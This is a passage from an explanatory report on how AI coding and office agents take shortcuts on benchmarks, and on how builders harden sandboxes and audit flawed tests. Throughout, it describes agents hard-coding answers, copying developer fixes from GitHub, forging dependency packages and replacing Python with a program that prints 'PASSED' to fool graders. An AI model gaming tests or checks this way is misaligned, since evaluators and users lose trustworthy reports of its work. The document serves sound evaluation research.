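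Agents cheated more often on the impossible versions of easy SWE-bench tasks than on those of hard ones. Zhong and colleagues suggest that on a hard task, even cheating may require an agent to spend longer understanding the code. This result is compatible with the argument from complexity, because that argument compares a shortcut with honest work, and no honest work could succeed on these impossible tasks.

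### Why these rates don't apply to ordinary benchmarks

In *BAITBENCH*, researchers put shortcuts in every task, and agents took them 57.1% of the time. If only 5% of an ordinary benchmark's tasks contained a usable shortcut, and agents took it just as often, they would use one in about 3% of attempts.

Even that assumes agents would find every shortcut equally tempting. Within *BAITBENCH*, the rate was 82.5% on the task with repeated entities and 16.3% on the task with random labels, so a different mix of tasks would have produced a different average. In small preliminary experiments, the same researchers gave five agents an open-ended project to improve a language model's training. They saw no clear cheating, even when they set unrealistic targets.

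The rates in *ImpossibleBench* come from tasks that agents cannot pass honestly, which are rare in a sound benchmark. Agents can take shortcuts much less often when honest success is possible. In *EvilGenie*, GPT-5 running in Codex hard-coded answers on one of 145 problems with clear specifications, but on four of nine where the tests rejected valid answers or contradicted the problem.

A model can cheat at very different rates even on similar impossible tasks. Claude Sonnet 4 cheated on 33% of the nine faulty problems in Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld's study and about 5% of the altered LiveCodeBench problems in *ImpossibleBench*. Comparing the two results, Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld suggest that a model may be more willing to write in an answer that is valid but different from its own than one that is plainly wrong. With only nine problems, chance may also explain part of the difference.

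An impossible case can still help detect shortcuts in an ordinary benchmark. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) describes agents whose working folders contained saved results from earlier evaluations. One case in the benchmark was accidentally impossible, and the agents that had read the saved answers revealed this by passing it. An impossible case detects only shortcuts that also work on that case. An agent that copied a real fix from a project's history would fail it, just as an honest agent would.

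## How can a complex benchmark be built so that shortcuts do not pay?

A shortcut helps an agent when it takes less work than the intended route and the grader accepts the result. Benchmark builders can try to make the shortcut harder than the intended route, for example by moving a file of answers out of the agent's reach. They can also check more of the task, so that an agent that skips the work fails. Either approach, taken too far, can fail agents that did the task properly.

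### Four changes to a sandbox

Thaman mainly tried to make shortcuts take more effort. In the original sandbox, agents could read grading scripts and leftover data. Thaman made four changes, first separately and then together.

| Change | How it works | Exploit rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | Original sandbox | 6.5% |
| Random values | Each attempt has new file names, or a random code that must appear in later files | 5.2% |
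| Step verification | The grader checks that each output came from the required work | 4.4% |
| Less file access | The agent can't see leftover data, decoys or grading files | 4.1% |
| Protected grading | The grader rejects badly formatted output, and the agent can't alter the grading files | 3.8% |
| All four | | 0.8% |

The success rate was 83.2% before the changes and 82.8% after all four, a difference that chance could easily explain. This suggests that agents had mostly used shortcuts to save effort on tasks they could do anyway. For example, the agent that had copied request IDs from the grader's index file solved the task honestly once it couldn't see that file.

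The four separate reductions add up to 8.5 percentage points, which is more than the original rate. The changes' effects must overlap, so the experiment can't show how much each one contributed to the final reduction.

The original rate of 6.5% is also puzzling because the average for Thaman's standard steps was 4.6%, although the success rates behind the two figures are almost the same. If opening a decoy can count as an exploit, removing the decoys lowers the exploit rate even if agents are just as willing to cheat. That still helps a benchmark builder, who needs to reduce shortcuts rather than make agents more honest.

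### Grade the patch somewhere else

*SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026) makes similar changes to a widely used benchmark. It reports that one model had copied the developers' fix word for word from GitHub on 351 of the tasks it passed. With GitHub blocked, the model passed only 237 of those tasks.

They removed the fixes from the git history and cut off the agent's network access to everything except the model. Some agents that couldn't download a fix then forged a version of a package that the project depended on. The forgery didn't appear in the agent's patch, but it could affect the grade because the tests ran in the sandbox the agent had just used. A test script got full marks by replacing Python with a program that printed "PASSED", without changing the project's code.

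The new version applies the agent's patch to a clean copy of the project and runs the tests there, so changes outside the patch have no effect. BenchJack's automatic repairs had made little difference on some benchmarks because the repairs left the agent and the grader running together.

### Show the agent more tests

Zhao and colleagues tried to make SpecBench's visible tests cover more of the task. Normally, these tests check one feature at a time. In this experiment, some agents could also see tests that combined features, and others saw combined tests about as difficult as the hidden ones. The hidden tests stayed the same.

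The gap between visible and hidden scores fell from 35 points to 9 on the SQL database but grew by 25 points on the C compiler. It hardly changed on several other tasks.

Zhao and colleagues explain that more tests help when an agent can do the task but lacks feedback. In a compiler, many parts depend on each other, and the agent struggled to pass a larger set of tests whose requirements for the same code conflicted.

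The SQL result is weaker than it looks, because a change of 26 points is only about three of the task's hidden tests. The gap can also shrink without the database improving, because harder visible tests lower the visible score. The hidden score alone would show whether the database had improved.

Visible tests also give the agent more cases to memorise. The fake compiler that looked up stored answers would need only one more entry for each new test. A large set of tests can also miss a whole area of the task, as the suite of more than 900 valid programs did for the compiler that Claude Opus 4.6 wrote.

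### Check what the agent leaves alone

*ClawForge* (Lai, Xia and colleagues, 2026) generates each task's instruction, starting state, reference solution and checks together from a template. The templates have slots for details such as a city, recipient or date, so builders can produce new versions of a task whose checks already match. The agent does office work by typing commands that control a task board, a calendar, email and files.

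In one task, the user says that work on a release in Berlin is partly done and only the review meeting is missing. The agent should look at what is there, read the release notes, refresh a handoff file, add the meeting to the calendar and leave the rest alone. The main checks are:

- The existing item is still on the task board.
- The agent has not created another task.
- The agent has created a file with "handoff" in its path.
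- The agent has added a calendar event.

The order of the commands doesn't matter. *STAGE-Claw* (2026) gives a similar general definition of success, in which an agent must reach one of a set of acceptable final states without changing what should stay the same.

An agent that does nothing meets two of the four conditions because it leaves the board as it was, but it fails because a pass requires all four. An agent that sets up the whole release from scratch without looking at the board also fails, because it creates a duplicate task. In a similar scenario, where the agent must resume interrupted work, success ranged from 17% to 90% across seven models. The models that didn't look first tended to recreate what was already there.

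These checks still leave room for shortcuts. The handoff check covers only the file's path, so an agent could apparently pass with an empty file, without reading the release notes. Changing Berlin to Paris wouldn't reveal this, because the empty file would still pass. Other variations in ClawForge do catch a shortcut. For example, an agent that always adds a meeting fails when the missing item is the board task instead.

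The best model, Claude Opus 4.6, passed 45.3% of the 362 tasks. Lai and colleagues ran the benchmark without repeats and give no confidence intervals, so small differences between models mean little. The low scores suggest that no model found a shortcut that works everywhere, but they can also mean that the benchmark is rejecting correct work.

### When correct work fails

OpenAI found many such rejections in SWE-bench Verified, which it created in 2024 by having experts filter the original SWE-bench tasks. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) describes an audit of 138 of the 500 tasks, chosen because o3 did not solve them consistently in 64 attempts. At least six experienced software engineers reviewed each task, and another team rechecked any problem they found.

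Reviewers found serious flaws in 59.4% of the 138 tasks they examined. In 35.5% of the tasks, the tests required implementation details that the task description didn't mention. In 18.8%, the tests required extra features, and the other 5.1% had various other problems. For example, one task asked for a change to Pylint, a tool that checks Python code. The tests imported a function called `get_annotation`, which the task description didn't mention, so a correct fix that used another name would fail.

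The 59.4% figure doesn't apply to the whole benchmark, because OpenAI chose to audit tasks that a strong model often failed. The 82 flawed tasks are 16% of the full 500, but the audit didn't cover 362 of those 500.

OpenAI recommended switching to SWE-bench Pro, but withdrew that advice after a second audit, described in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*. An automatic filter picked out 286 of the 731 public tasks. AI agents investigated these, and a researcher made the final decision, judging 200 to be broken (27.4% of the benchmark). Five software engineers also reviewed each task and found 249 broken (34.1%). OpenAI summarizes the result as about 30% broken. This figure includes tasks whose tests are too weak as well as those whose tests are too strict, so it isn't a rate of false rejection.

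OpenAI organised both audits, and its own models compete on these benchmarks, so outside checks are useful. *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, a forum post published before the second audit, describes a Claude-assisted review of 100 random tasks. The review found many tests that barely checked the required behaviour, and a task whose tests expected "is not one of" to give the same answer as "is one of", so a correct program would fail.

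*Spec-Test Coverage Gap* (Aggarwal and Hu, 2026) used two language models to look only for tests that demand more than the task states. Both models flagged 23% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified and 35% of those in SWE-bench Pro. On tasks already known to be either overly strict or fine, the pair caught 89% of the overly strict ones and wrongly flagged 4% of the others. The false-alarm rate may be higher in general, because nearly every leading agent solved the tasks known to be fine.

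Aggarwal and Hu then had a model loosen the tests on flagged tasks in SWE-bench Verified and regraded 2,186 patches that had failed. Of these, 61% now passed, enough to raise some agents' scores by 12 percentage points. Some of these patches may still have been wrong, since 29% of failed patches also passed when the researchers forced the model to loosen tests that neither judge had flagged.

*What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?* (2026) applies a stricter standard to SWE-Gym, a set of similar tasks for training agents. It counts a task as rejecting correct work only if an actual alternative fix fails its tests. By that standard, 1,091 of 2,265 tasks were flawed, although language models still had to judge whether each alternative was correct.

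### Strict tests can reward memory

Overly strict tests can make a shortcut more valuable. If the tests require a function name that the task description doesn't give, an agent that solves the problem honestly will probably fail, while one that remembers the original fix can pass. OpenAI identified 31 tasks in SWE-bench Verified that GPT-5.2 solved even though they seemed almost impossible to solve from the description. In one, the tests required a parameter called `edit_only`. The model's reasoning shows that it remembered the parameter from a later version of the software.

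Adding tests to catch wrong patches can create the same problem. *SWE-ABS* (2026) strengthened the tests for all 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified, then found that the new tests for 53 tasks were tied to details of the developers' fix and corrected them before reporting results. *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (2026) points out that 53 in 500 is the share of tasks with a bad new test, not the share of correct patches that the new tests would reject.

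Builders can check for both kinds of error by running attempts whose correct grade they already know. An empty patch should fail, and a correct solution by someone who has never seen the reference should pass. When Dan and colleagues rewrote an unclear instruction in SWE-bench Pro, they kept the change only if a second engineer, working from the new text alone, wrote a solution that passed the hidden tests. On all 642 tasks in the final version, the reference solution passes and an empty patch fails.

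Dan and colleagues repaired or removed 480 of the original 731 tasks. Claude Opus 5 now solves 99.4% of the remaining tasks, but this score probably overstates its ability. They chose some tasks for repair or removal by examining the failures of four agents, including Claude Opus 5 running in the same software.

### Should the route matter?

A builder can also try to prevent shortcuts by prescribing how the agent must work. Thaman's step verification can require that an output came from a particular command, so an agent that does the same calculation with another tool would fail. Step verification alone lowered the exploit rate by 2.1 percentage points. If it had also failed one in 40 successful attempts, it would have rejected about as many good attempts as the number of exploits it prevented. The steady success rate suggests that this didn't happen, but it might with agents that have other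 habits or tools.

A benchmark can reasonably require a procedure when it is part of the job. The shop's policy says that an agent must get Mei Davis's confirmation before filing her return, so it is fair to check for that confirmation, but not to check which order the agent looked up first. When several routes are legitimate, the grader can instead check for something that is hard to produce without doing the work, such as correct results on new data.

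The evaluator can also report the route separately from the result, as Thaman does, because a combined score can hide what happened. For example, the strict formula for corrupt successes gives Sophia's agent the same zero as an agent that never cancelled her flights.

### What a benchmark report should disclose

The checklist that Zhu and colleagues wrote already asks for the scores of trivial agents. To let readers judge how far shortcuts affect a score, a report should also include:

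- The ability the benchmark is meant to measure, and which routes don't count.
- What the agent could read, change and reach over the network, and whether the grader ran in the same environment.
- Whether the reference solution passes every task, and how often correct solutions by people who haven't seen it pass.
- How the evaluators chose which trajectories to review, how accurate any judge was, and what the score would be with unearned passes counted as failures or thrown away.
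- The number of attempts per task, the uncertainty in the score, and separate results for tasks of different lengths or with different numbers of participants.
- The version of the benchmark, which tasks the builders changed or removed, who made those decisions, and whether they relied on the failures of models that now appear in the results.
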